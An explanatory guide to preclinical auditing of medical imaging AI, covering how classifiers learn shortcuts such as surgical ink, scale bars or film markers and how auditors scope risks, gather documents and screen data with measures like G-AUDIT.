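# Auditing medical imaging AI before clinical use: how to find models that are right for the wrong reasons

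## What a wrong-reason prediction is and why test accuracy hides it

Medical imaging AI takes an image of a patient, such as a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a magnified photograph of a mole, and returns a diagnosis or a score for how likely a disease is. The systems discussed here are deep neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a network can do very well in tests and still fail in a hospital, often because it has picked up on something in the images that accompanied the disease but wasn't a sign of it. An algorithmic audit is a structured search for a model's errors, their causes and their consequences in a stated clinical task. A preclinical audit takes place before the model's output affects any patient's care.

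### How developers train and score a classifier

An image classifier is a function that turns pixel values into a score between 0 and 1, using many adjustable values called weights. To train it, developers collect images and label each one "diseased" or "healthy". They run the images through the classifier, measure how far the scores are from the labels (the loss), and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the loss. After many rounds, the scores fit the labels well. Because the procedure doesn't specify which features of a lung or patch of skin indicate disease, the classifier can come to rely on any pixel pattern that lowers the loss.

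Before building a model, developers usually set some images aside at random. They compare versions of the model on one part of these, the validation set, and keep another part, the test set, for the final score. Scoring requires ground truth, the reference answer for each case, which may come from surgery, a CT scan or following the patient for some months.

The score has to become a yes or a no somewhere, and the operating point is the score above which the model calls a case positive. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, a paper on melanoma classifiers, give 0.5 as the default and expect a medical professional to move it to suit the clinic. Once it is fixed, two shares describe the result:

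Sensitivity = diseased cases flagged / all diseased cases

Specificity = healthy cases not flagged / all healthy cases

Lowering the operating point raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots this tradeoff over every possible operating point, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scoring has an AUC of 0.5. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay high even when sensitivity or specificity falls sharply at the operating point in use.

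### A letter on the film

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not evidence of the disease and may not predict the label elsewhere. Shortcut learning occurs when a model comes to rely on such a feature during training. Some researchers call the result the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, unintended changes in its handler's posture and expression.

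A model can score well on a test set without learning anything about lungs. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 chest films, 200 of them from patients with the disease. One X-ray room, where most of the sick patients happen to be scheduled, prints a letter in the corner of its films. The letter appears on 180 of the 200 diseased films and 40 of the 800 healthy ones. A model that detects only the letter flags 180 of the diseased films, a sensitivity of 90%, and correctly clears 760 of the healthy films, a specificity of 95%. Its AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen diseased film above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. The diseased film has the letter and the healthy one lacks it with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. The two films tie with probability 0.14, which adds 0.07, so the AUC is 0.925.

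The same model gives quite different results when the letter's distribution changes. In each row below, 200 of 1,000 films are diseased.

| Where the model runs | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 90% | 95% | 0.925 | 94% |
| No film carries the letter | 0% | 100% | 0.5 | 80% |
| Every film carries the letter | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 20% |

When no film carries the letter, the model labels every patient healthy. Its accuracy (the share of answers that are right) is still 80%, because 80% of the patients are healthy.

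A randomly chosen test set would not reveal the problem, because the letter would appear in about the same proportions as in the training set. Suppose the developers had held out 300 of the 1,000 films at random. That set would contain about 60 diseased films, 54 of them with the letter, and about 240 healthy films, 12 of them with the letter. The letter-reading model would again classify about 90% of the diseased films and 95% of the healthy films correctly. A larger test set from the same hospital would only estimate these misleading figures more precisely. The model's training and test scores would also be similar, so the developers would not see the gap that usually warns of a bad model.

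Let y be the diagnosis, x the image and z the shortcut within it. Pathak and colleagues describe the case as dangerous when P(y | z) is close to P(y | x) in the training data, so that knowing the shortcut is nearly as good as knowing the whole image. A random split preserves roughly the same P(y | z) in the test set. In the invented hospital, the chance of disease is 82% with the letter (180 of 220) and under 3% without it (20 of 780). The rule is worthless at a hospital that uses no letters, because the chance of disease without a letter there is the prevalence, 20%.

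Training and model selection can also favor the wrong cue. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that when several cues predict the label, networks tend to settle on the simple ones that are easy to fit. A letter has one shape, sits in one corner and contrasts sharply with its background, while early pneumonia has none of these features. If one version of the model relies on the lungs and reaches 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and another relies on the letter and reaches 90% and 95%, a developer who goes by the validation score will choose the version that relies on the letter.

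Splitting the random test set into films with the letter and films without it would expose the shortcut, because the AUC would be 0.5 in each group. But someone would have to suspect the letter first, and the informative films are scarce. The 300 held-out films include about six diseased ones without the letter. Delzer and Bender found in their experiments that this scarcity makes choosing among models unreliable even for developers trying to correct a known shortcut.

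### Surgical ink and melanoma

Dermatologists examine moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifier that reduces the shine of the skin, and they often mark suspicious ones with a surgical pen. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, studied how the ink affected a convolutional neural network (the standard design for images at the time) already approved as a medical device in the European market. The network had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images.

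Between August and November 2018, the researchers assembled pictures of 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas). Each lesion appeared once without ink and once with gentian violet, a purple surgical dye. For a third set, they cropped the pictures by hand to show only the lesion. The network scored all three sets. The counts of benign moles in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

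| Image set | Sensitivity | Specificity | Benign moles flagged, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped to the lesion | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the number of benign moles that the network called melanoma. The design makes this hard to explain away, because each lesion serves as its own comparison: the mole is the same mole in both pictures. The 95% confidence intervals for specificity, 76.0–89.8% without ink and 36.7–55.2% with it, lie far apart. (Sensitivity is another matter. With 23 melanomas, the change from 95.7% to 100% is a single lesion.)

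The AUC fell by less than 0.05, while specificity fell by 38 percentage points. The ink probably raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike. Most melanomas in the inked set still ranked above most moles, so the AUC changed little, but many moles now scored above the operating point, which lowered specificity.

Only the comparison between the first two rows isolates the effect of ink. Cropped pictures gave better results than even the ink-free ones, so cropping must have changed something besides ink, perhaps the surrounding skin or the apparent size of the lesion. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the ink effect arose because ink was more common on the melanomas in the training images, but this is a conjecture, since the training data are proprietary and outsiders could not count how many images had ink.

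Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei later made the conjecture more plausible by creating the suspected imbalance on purpose. From 35,574 public images in the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, they removed the benign lesions with ink and duplicated each inked melanoma 20 times with random alterations. A network trained on these images reached an AUC of 0.990 on the ink-free pictures of the same 130 lesions and 0.902 on the inked ones. An imbalance in the training data is therefore enough to produce such an effect, though an experiment with an imbalance this crude cannot show what went wrong in the commercial product. They then added a second output to detect ink from the network's internal features, and trained the network to make that detection fail. The best variant raised the AUC on inked pictures to 0.957, still below the ink-free figure.

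Scale bars caused errors as well as ink. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, digitally added the scale bars of six manufacturers to the 130 lesions and ran them through a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images. Without a scale bar, the network's specificity was 87.9%. Four of the six bars cut it to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network called all 107 benign moles melanomas. Two bars also significantly lowered the AUC, one of them to 0.520, which is close to chance. Two of the six bars caused no significant loss of specificity, so an auditor who tested with only one of those would have missed the fault.

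These networks are several years old, so their results don't show how melanoma software now on sale handles ink. The public data still contains ink marks. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) describes searching the ISIC 2019 images by hand for black, purple, green, red or blue marks, some of them on the lesion, and outlining each one so that developers can train models to recognise them.

### Whether a correct answer can be an error

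A wrong-reason prediction is a correct output that rests on a shortcut rather than on signs of the disease. Ordinary scoring counts it as a success, but *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) would count it as an error. The paper adapts a general audit procedure to medicine and tries it on a hip fracture detector. Its definition of an error covers every inaccurate output and also correct outputs that come from a clearly flawed decision process, because these indicate a high risk of future errors and deserve similar caution. It also distinguishes a single error from a failure mode, which is a condition under which the model errs repeatedly. On this view, a wrong-reason prediction is an early sign of a failure mode, seen in a case where it does no harm.

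The diagnoses of the test patients are already known, so a test score matters as a forecast of how the model will perform on new patients. That forecast holds only if whatever produced the right answers in the test is also present in the clinic. If the model relied on purple pen marks, the forecast depends on how clinic staff use the pen.

The ink study seems to contain one such case. The network flagged 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it. Ink was meant to be the only difference between the two pictures of the melanoma it initially missed. Catching that melanoma counts as an improvement in the test results, but the same response to ink also led the network to flag 41 more benign moles as suspected cancer. A borderline score can shift between two photographs anyway, so this one lesion is an illustration and only weak evidence. The network flagged the other 22 melanomas with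 or without ink. Ink may have raised their scores, but it did not decide the answers, so those 22 should not be discounted just because ink was in the picture. A correct prediction should be discounted only if the answer would have changed without the shortcut.

One could reasonably reply to Liu and colleagues that medicine routinely relies on indicators that do not cause the disease. The white patch on a chest film, for example, is an effect of pneumonia. On this view, there is no reason to give up a correlate that has held for years and makes the model more accurate.

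The reply is right that "non-causal" is a poor test of harm, but it is a much weaker defense of the typical shortcut. The disease itself causes the white patch, which therefore appears wherever people have pneumonia. The letter depends on a room schedule, which a manager can change without telling anyone who works with the model. Even if the schedule never changes, the letter is a problem if the room gets its patients because a doctor already suspects the disease. The model then stays at 90% and 95%, but its predictions only reproduce the doctor's suspicion. It misses all 20 diseased patients without the letter, whom nobody had suspected yet and for whom a second reader would have been worth having.

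A non-causal feature can be harmless, but only under fairly strict conditions. Its link with the disease must hold wherever and whenever the model will be used. The feature must not result from the diagnosis the model is supposed to make. Among patients with the same value of the feature, the model must still separate the diseased from the healthy. Clinicians should also know that the score includes the feature, or they will count it twice. For example, a doctor who raises her estimate because the patient is 80 should know whether the software has already done so.

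A feature is also harmless when it does not differ between the classes the model has to tell apart. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that sorted melanomas by whether they had grown into deeper skin. Its developers knew about the ink problem but kept the inked pictures because every lesion in the set needed excision and none was benign, so the network could not use ink to separate moles from melanomas. They acknowledged a theoretical risk that clinicians outline the more suspicious-looking lesions, such as thick melanomas, in which case ink would predict the label. Counting the inked pictures in each class would show whether it did.

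The rule of Liu and colleagues works best as a default. Auditors should treat a wrong-reason prediction as an error until there is evidence that the feature meets the conditions above. Without that exception, auditors would reject models for using a patient's age, which doctors also use.

### Where shortcuts come from

An auditor who knows how a shortcut got into the images knows who to ask about it and what change would stop it from working. The categories overlap, since a hospital's own marker is both text and a clue to where the image was taken. One image can also contain several kinds of shortcut.

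Some shortcuts are traces of care that the patient has already received or is about to receive, such as surgical ink or the chest drain that doctors insert for a collapsed lung. These shortcuts can be very strong because a clinician put them there in response to the disease. For the same reason, they are the least useful to the patient, and they are missing from the untreated cases that a diagnostic model is meant to find.

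Acquisition equipment leaves subtler signs. Delzer and Bender mention networks that seemed to detect cancer in tissue slides but relied on the staining pattern of a scanner or laboratory. In the ISIC images, the instrument can largely be identified from the image dimensions, and eight sizes account for 98% of the images that Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used. When they trained networks to discard this information, the effect on photographs from a hospital in Seoul depended on the network's design. The AUC rose from 0.768 to 0.857 with one design and fell from 0.704 to 0.617 with another. The presence of an equipment signature is therefore not enough to tell how much a given model depends on it, or whether removing it will help.

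The site where a scan was taken can hint at the diagnosis when hospitals contribute different mixes of patients. Liu and colleagues applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of images varies most, to brain MRI scans from several hospitals. When the scans had not been normalised (brought to a common scale), the largest differences were between hospitals. If one of those hospitals had supplied more patients than healthy volunteers, a model could have done well by recognising the hospital. Researchers found this fault in COVID-19 chest X-ray models. Workflow can create the same problem within a single hospital, as with the X-ray room in the invented example.

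Text and markers, such as burned-in letters, rulers, scale bars and copyright tags, are the easiest cues to see. Delzer and Bender cite a pneumonia model that relied on hospital-specific markers, which correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Cropping removes text and markers when they are in a corner, but not when they lie across the lesion. Winkler's group advised having an experienced dermatologist do the cropping so that nothing of diagnostic value is lost.

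Patient demographics are the hardest shortcuts to deal with because they cannot be cropped out like a foreign object. Age and sex show in the anatomy itself, and Pathak and colleagues list skin tone among the shortcuts in skin lesion analysis. Age may also be a true risk factor, so a model that responds to it is not clearly flawed. The problem arises when the model uses age instead of signs of the disease. A model that gives old patients high scores and young patients low scores can reach a respectable AUC in a clinic that sees both, yet be no better than chance at telling which of two 70-year-olds is ill.

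## Setting the scope of the audit and ranking the risks

An auditor can't test a model for every shortcut it might have learned. Liu and colleagues call the number of factors that could distort a medical model's results close to infinite, and many of them aren't recorded in any database, so a clinician has to label the images for them by hand. So before testing anything, the auditor works out what the model is for, what could go wrong in that use and which failures would hurt patients most.

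The procedure comes from Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. Their 2020 paper, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, sets out five stages for a company that audits its own products before launch: scoping, mapping, artifact collection (gathering documents and other materials), testing and reflection. The standard for the audit is the company's declared ethical principles. They illustrated the stages with two invented clients, one wanting a tool to screen for child abuse and the other a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. Liu and colleagues kept the stages but changed the standard. They reasoned that medical AI projects already share the aim of improving patients' health and distributing care fairly, so a medical audit can concentrate on what the model is supposed to do and for whom.

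### Intended use and intended impact

Scoping begins with the developer's intended use statement, which regulators require. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, asks that it describe the disease and the patients the device is for. The auditor compares the statement with how the hospital plans to use the system, including on which patients, in which department, who will see the output and whether a person will check it. The auditor notes any mismatch to test later. Raji and colleagues advise auditors to interact with the system itself as little as possible at this stage.

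Liu and colleagues use a hip fracture detector as their running example. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) put it through the whole procedure in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*. The detector was intended to find fractures at the top of the thigh bone on frontal X-rays of emergency patients. A positive result would lead to admission under the orthopaedic team and more imaging if necessary. The researchers excluded hips with metal implants because they regarded fractures in operated hips as a different kind of injury. This removed 18,981 of 69,344 hip images, more than a quarter, so a hospital would need a plan for patients with implants before relying on the detector.

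The intended impact is the improvement in care that would justify using the model. For the hip detector, this included faster admission and surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. Doctors fail to reach a diagnosis from the first X-ray in up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture, and only about a third of the patients they send for more imaging have a fracture. Because the detector was meant to spare patients this extra step, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues credited doctors with finding a fracture only when they called it definite, and not when they answered "likely fracture, needs further imaging".

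The intended use also determines how much a shortcut matters. A collapsed-lung detector that relies on chest drains might work tolerably well for retrieving treated cases from an archive for a research project, but not for finding untreated ones in an emergency department.

By the end of scoping, the auditor should have written down both statements and a list of outcomes that must never happen. Liu and colleagues compare these outcomes to operating on the wrong limb. For a hip fracture detector, one could be sending home a patient whose fracture is obvious on the X-ray.

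### Mapping what happens before and after the model

The auditor starts the mapping stage with the two statements, published evidence about similar systems, and a list of people to interview. The auditor then traces how images reach the model and what staff do with its outputs. From this, the auditor produces a map of the clinical pathway and a ranked list of possible failures.

A product may contain more than one model. In the hip study, several helper models removed unsuitable films before the fracture model analysed the rest, and people checked every film the helper models kept. A hospital that dropped the human check would be running a different system from the one studied.

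Most shortcuts enter at the steps before the model, so the auditor asks who gets an X-ray and why, on which machine, and after what treatment. For the steps after the model, the auditor asks who acts on the output and what would catch a mistake. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested their model on emergency patients because side-on films and CT scans are often not immediately available in emergency departments, and treatment often starts before a radiologist has written a formal report. A wrong answer could therefore affect a patient before the usual checks.

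Raji and colleagues recommend interviewing the people who built the system, because decisions that are sensible on their own can combine badly. In the invented hospital, one person reasonably sent the sick patients to one X-ray room and another reasonably trained a model on the lettered films, but neither was in a position to see the shortcut.

Liu and colleagues also suggest drawing a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For a collapsed-lung detector, part of it might look like this:

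- collapsed lung → air around the lung → dark band on the film
- collapsed lung → doctor's diagnosis → chest drain → tube on the film
- serious illness of any kind → patient can't stand → portable X-ray machine → "portable" marker on the film

To classify a feature, the auditor traces the arrows back from it to the disease and checks whether any step involved a human decision. No decision lies between the disease and the dark band, so the band is a sign of disease. The tube is a trace of care, because a doctor had to recognise the collapsed lung and treat it. The marker is also a trace of care, but it is less specific to collapsed lung, since many illnesses keep people in bed.

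It helps to mark on the diagram when the model will run, because the films it reads won't yet show any trace of later care. Age needs to be drawn differently, with arrows from it to the disease and to the look of the bones and lungs, and none pointing back to age.

The diagram is limited by what the people who draw it know. Its most practical use is as a list of what to look for in the hospital's records. The list includes every trace of care on the diagram, such as whether the patient had a drain, which machine took the film, and in which room.

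### Ranking candidate shortcuts

Engineers in aerospace, chemical plants and medical device companies have long used failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to anticipate faults. A team writes down the steps of a process, lists the ways each could fail and what would follow, and scores every failure. Liu and colleagues combine the scores into a risk priority number, which in its usual form is a product:

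Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Severity is how bad the consequences are, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection is the chance of noticing the failure before it does harm, and failures that are hard to notice get a high score.

The hip audit scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. A severity of 1 was a minor failure with no injury and no need to intervene, while 4 was catastrophic, with possible injury or death and an extreme loss of trust. An occurrence of 1 meant once in six months at most, and 4 meant several times a day. The audit did not score detection because, in their existing workflow, staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures. The detection scores would have been nearly all the same, so multiplying by them would hardly have changed the ranking.

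A detection score is more useful where staff can catch some errors but not others. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, a study of dispensing at a teaching hospital in Sri Lanka, used a Canadian scale that includes detection. In a dispensary, a second person can catch some errors by comparing the packet with the prescription.

Suppose a hospital is considering a collapsed-lung detector for its emergency department. The audit team has listed three shortcuts the model might use but has no test results, so it scores each one as if the model relied on it. The team gives a weekly failure an occurrence score of 3 and a monthly failure a 2, and it gives an unnecessary scan a severity score of 2.

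| Candidate shortcut | Failure if the model relies on it | Severity | Occurrence | Product of the two | Detection | Product of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | Misses collapsed lungs that nobody has treated | 4 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| Patient's age | Misses collapsed lungs in older patients | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| "Portable" marker | Flags healthy patients X-rayed in bed | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

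The drain ranks first whether or not the score includes detection. Without detection, age and the marker tie, so a collapse missed once a month ranks level with a daily false alarm. Including detection breaks the tie, because a doctor who gets a false alarm will look at the film and see a normal lung, but a film the model has cleared may not get a second look. Liu and colleagues leave the choice of factors to the auditor. Leaving detection out made sense for the hip detector, but it would be a mistake here.

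The scores are also subjective. A second reviewer might worry that a false alarm could lead to an unnecessary drain and raise the marker's severity to 3. On the two-factor version, that one-point change would raise the marker's score from 8 to 12, the same as the drain's. Two four-point scales can produce only nine different products, so ties are common. Multiplication also treats a severity of 4 as exactly twice as bad as a severity of 2, which nobody has measured.

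For these reasons, auditors should use the number only to rank risks. Liu and colleagues warn that it does not measure safety and that auditors should not invent a cutoff below which a risk is acceptable. They use the ranking to decide what to test first and which unlabelled subgroups are worth labelling. The ranking can also serve as a baseline for later audits that use the same scales. It would be sensible to test everything on the must-never-happen list, whatever its number. The first ranking is provisional, and Raji and colleagues have auditors revise it as test results come in. If digitally removing the drain from a set of films leaves the model's scores unchanged, for example, the drain can move down the ranking.

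FMEA has known weaknesses even when the team uses it as intended. Liu and colleagues mention incompleteness and poor reproducibility, meaning that different teams can get different results from the same process. In *Algorithmic prediction of failure modes in healthcare* (2020), Kobo-Greenhut, Sharlin and colleagues call it the most widely used method in health care for identifying hazards in advance, but criticise its dependence on brainstorming, which takes a lot of staff time and still produces an incomplete list.

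Incompleteness is the more serious problem when looking for shortcuts, because a shortcut that nobody thinks of is never scored. In the hip audit, a radiologist defined the important fracture types in advance, but she found the most striking cluster of errors, in patients with diseased or deformed bones, only when she reviewed the model's mistakes one by one. An audit plan should therefore include time to search for problems without a particular shortcut in mind.

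### Documents to obtain

For artifact collection, the auditor turns the results of mapping into a checklist, requests each item and records what is missing. Four kinds of document matter most for shortcuts:

- Datasheets describe where a set of images came from, which patients are in it and how people labelled it. The developer should supply them for the training and test data, and the hospital should write one for its own images.
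- A data flow diagram follows an image from the scanner to the model, including any cropping or rescaling and the rules for rejecting poor images. From it the auditor can tell, for instance, whether a letter in the corner of a film ever reaches the model.
- A model summary, or model card, gives the design, version and developers. A product with several models needs one for each.
- Earlier evaluations include test results from the developer and from other hospitals, interviews with users, and any saliency maps already made.

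Datasheets can reveal gaps that a headline figure doesn't show. For an imaginary smile detector, Raji and colleagues checked a public collection of celebrity faces. The sexes were fairly evenly represented, at 58% female, but almost 78% of the people were 45 or younger. These documents are often scattered between teams or don't exist, in which case the auditor may have to write them. Raji and colleagues also advise against yes-or-no questions, which encourage people to tick boxes. "How did you check for markers on the films?" will get a more useful answer than "Did you check for markers?"

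Liu and colleagues give access to the complete training data a low priority because a deep network can make almost no errors on its training images and still do badly elsewhere, so its training errors are a poor guide to its errors in use. This argument is good for errors but weaker for shortcuts, which arise from features and diagnoses occurring together in the training images. A datasheet may list how many melanomas the images include but not how many of them appear with ink. An auditor who can't have the images should at least ask the developer to count how often each candidate shortcut appears with each diagnosis.

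Sometimes nobody has the information. The hip researchers had no record of which X-ray machines or settings had produced their films, so they couldn't compare the detector's errors by machine. That comparison would have been worth making, judging by the title of a 2019 paper that Oakden-Rayner lists among her publications in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021): *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. An audit report should name any known risk that the auditor had no data to test, so that readers don't assume it was tested and ruled out.

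### How much access the auditor needs

The tests an auditor can run depend on how much access the developer allows. Each level of access in the table also permits the tests in the rows above it.

| Access | Tests it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Stored outputs for a fixed set of images | Reviewing errors; comparing subgroups whose attributes are on record |
| Outputs for any image the auditor submits | Testing at another hospital; editing images; making saliency maps by covering parts of an image |
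| The full model, including its weights | Making saliency maps from the network's internal calculations; finding out which attributes it encodes and whether it uses them |

An auditor with black-box access can submit new images through a web portal or programming interface, and one with white-box access can work with the code and weights. Liu and colleagues think black-box access provides most of the benefit, and they note that developers rarely agree to more because they want to protect their intellectual property. They are clearly right about tests that edit images, since the studies of surgical ink and scale bars needed only a commercial network's outputs. But an auditor can't check directly through a portal whether a network's internal features encode a patient's sex or hospital.

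If the model returns only "positive" or "negative", the auditor can calculate sensitivity and specificity but can't plot the full ROC curve or calculate the AUC. The auditor also won't notice a shortcut that changes scores without moving them across the operating point. It's worth asking for the raw scores early, since the developer can provide them without revealing anything about the weights.

### Who should carry out the audit

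Developers have the best access and can fix what they find, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. Raji and colleagues, who propose audits by a company's own staff, concede that such auditors share an interest with the team they are examining and that the audit can turn into reputation management.

Oakden-Rayner, who defined the fracture subgroups and reviewed the errors herself in the hip audit, had also helped to develop the detector. She and her colleagues nevertheless reported that the detector would have been unusable at a second hospital at its original operating point. This shows that insiders can publish unwelcome findings, but readers can't judge whether an outsider would have looked for problems elsewhere.

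A hospital knows its own patients and routines and has the images that matter most to it. It can't retrain the model, but it can restrict who uses the model and on which patients. It has trouble finding staff for audits because the work takes clinical and computing skills that medical schools don't teach together. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that imaging departments appoint a radiologist able to audit their AI systems regularly. The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) quotes Oakden-Rayner as saying that the college was writing audit into its practice standards.

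Independent auditors have the least stake in the result, but they usually also have the least access. According to Raji and colleagues, they typically see only a model's outputs, because companies protect training data and unfinished versions as trade secrets. Independent auditors therefore lack the documents that would have suggested where to look for problems.

Liu and colleagues don't specify who should be in charge, but they want developers and users to work together. Xiaoxuan Liu repeats this advice in *AI in health*, a University of Birmingham statement about the framework. To divide the work of finding shortcuts in a workable way, the developer could supply the documents and the counts, while the hospital chooses the test images and withholds them until the model is final so that the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. If the hospital lacks the skills, an outside auditor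 could take its place under the same terms.

### What an auditor can't know before deployment

Outsiders have usually audited AI systems after release. In one case, researchers tested commercial face analysis products and found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Preclinical auditors borrow from this work by comparing subgroups and reviewing errors systematically. They can also use safety reports about similar products already on the market.

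An audit before clinical use has no live data from the model and no adverse event reports about it. The auditor also can't observe whether clinicians trust the output too much, ignore it or use the model on patients it wasn't designed for. The hip study compared the detector with doctors who read the same films separately, so it can't show what a tired doctor does when the software disagrees with her. Interviews and trial runs with staff can suggest what to expect, but people don't always behave as they predict.

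Auditing a model before deployment can prevent harm, and it also lets researchers establish the ground truth for each test case. Hospitals don't routinely collect ground truth in daily use, so a later audit may have to rely on complaints and incident registers, which include a missed fracture only if somebody later found and reported it.

Good preclinical results don't guarantee that software will help patients. Oakden-Rayner describes how such results led American breast screening programmes to adopt computer-aided detection widely in the 1990s and 2000s. The expected benefit to patients didn't appear, and the software may have done harm. She thinks the best remedy is a randomised trial, which measures what happens to patients when a hospital uses the model, but trials are slow and expensive, and many products reach the market without one. She and her colleagues planned a trial of the hip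 fracture detector as the next step after the audit.

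## Screening the data for possible shortcuts

The ranked candidate shortcuts are still guesses, but the auditor can check many of them against the images and the hospital's records, often before anyone has trained a model. An attribute is any recorded property of the patient or the image other than the diagnosis. For each one, the auditor measures what *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) calls utility and detectability. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability is how well a network can recover the attribute from the image.

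An attribute can become a shortcut only if it predicts the disease and the network can detect it. In the invented hospital, the letter in the corner of the film meets both conditions. If the developers cropped the corner off every film, the network couldn't detect the letter. If the hospital assigned patients to X-ray rooms at random, the letter would no longer predict the disease.

It's worth screening the test images as well as the training images, since the same link in both would hide the shortcut.

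### Calculating utility

Utility is a quantity from information theory called mutual information. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a share p of the films is diseased, the entropy of the label Y is

H(Y) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when half the films are diseased and 0 when all of them have the same label. The utility of an attribute A is the amount by which knowing A reduces that uncertainty:

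MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains among films with the same value of A. For the letter, the calculation needs only four counts.

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total | Uncertainty about the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 180 | 40 | 220 | 0.684 bits |
| No letter | 20 | 760 | 780 | 0.172 bits |
| All films | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 0.722 bits |

The remaining uncertainty is 0.22 × 0.684 + 0.78 × 0.172 = 0.285 bits. Knowing the letter therefore reduces uncertainty about the label by 0.722 − 0.285 = 0.437 bits, or about 61%. The auditor can calculate this without any images, using only the counts requested from the developer.

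A much smaller utility can also matter. If the letter appeared on half the diseased films and a fifth of the healthy ones, its utility would be only 0.05 bits, yet a model that used only the letter would reach an AUC of 0.65. Researchers rescale the utilities they publish to allow for the entropy of the variables and for the association expected by chance, so published values are not in plain bits.

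### Measuring detectability

To measure detectability, the auditor trains a network to predict the attribute from the image and compares its predictions with the records. Looking at the images isn't enough, because networks can detect attributes that people can't see, such as a patient's recorded race.

When an attribute is correlated with the disease, a network may predict the attribute accurately by detecting the disease instead. Suppose the developers have cropped the letter out of the 1,000 films, and a network that recognises the disease perfectly is tested on which films originally had the letter. If it predicts "letter" for every diseased film and "no letter" for every healthy one, it will be right on 940 films, even though the letter no longer appears in any of them.

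Pavlak and colleagues produced this illusion deliberately. They left a set of skin lesion images unaltered and recorded some of them as having an artifact that didn't exist, with a varying degree of correlation between the record and malignancy. When the correlation was reasonably strong, networks predicted the non-existent artifact well above chance. The remedy is to ask how much the prediction Â reveals about the attribute among images with the same diagnosis:

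CMI(Â;A|Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A,Y)

This measure, called conditional mutual information, gave confidence intervals that all included zero for the imaginary artifact. The correction reduced sensitivity only slightly. When the researchers added real noise to the images, the measure still registered it at a level so faint that the network's AUC for detecting it had fallen to 0.71.

They also checked whether the two measures predict harm. They inserted artifacts into the images, trained models to recognise malignancy, and reversed the link between artifact and diagnosis in the test images. AUC fell further for artifacts with higher utility and, among artifacts of equal utility, for the more detectable ones. The procedure classed 32 of 36 combinations of artifact and strength of association as visible. The four it missed all involved light image compression, which barely affected the models. This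 is good evidence that the measures work, though it comes from inserted artifacts in a single collection of images.

### G-AUDIT step by step

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, turned the method into a general procedure called G-AUDIT, which also works on text and tables. For images, an auditor would carry it out as follows:

1. Collect the label and attributes for every image, and divide continuous attributes such as age into bins.
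2. Calculate the utility of each attribute, MI(A;Y).
3. Decide whether the disease shapes the image or the label comes from the image. In the usual diagnostic case the disease shapes the image, so separate the images by label.
4. Divide the images into several parts, or folds. Train a network on all but one fold to predict the attribute, and save its predictions for the remaining fold. Repeat until every image has a prediction, using separate networks for the diseased and healthy images if step 3 separated them.
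5. Pool the predictions and calculate detectability, MI(A;Â).
6. Plot each attribute as a point, with utility on one axis and detectability on the other. Ask clinicians about the attributes that are high on both.

Step 3 prevents the error with the imaginary artifact, but separating the images is wrong when the label depends on both the image and the attribute. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of patients who die of either a disease or trauma. The two may be unrelated among all patients, but a patient who died without wounds is more likely to have had the disease. Looking only at the dead therefore creates an association that doesn't otherwise exist.

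The researchers applied G-AUDIT to the 25,331 skin lesion images in the ISIC 2019 training set, with malignant or benign as the label. They dropped any image with a missing attribute.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Anatomical location | 0.012 | 0.169 |
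| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

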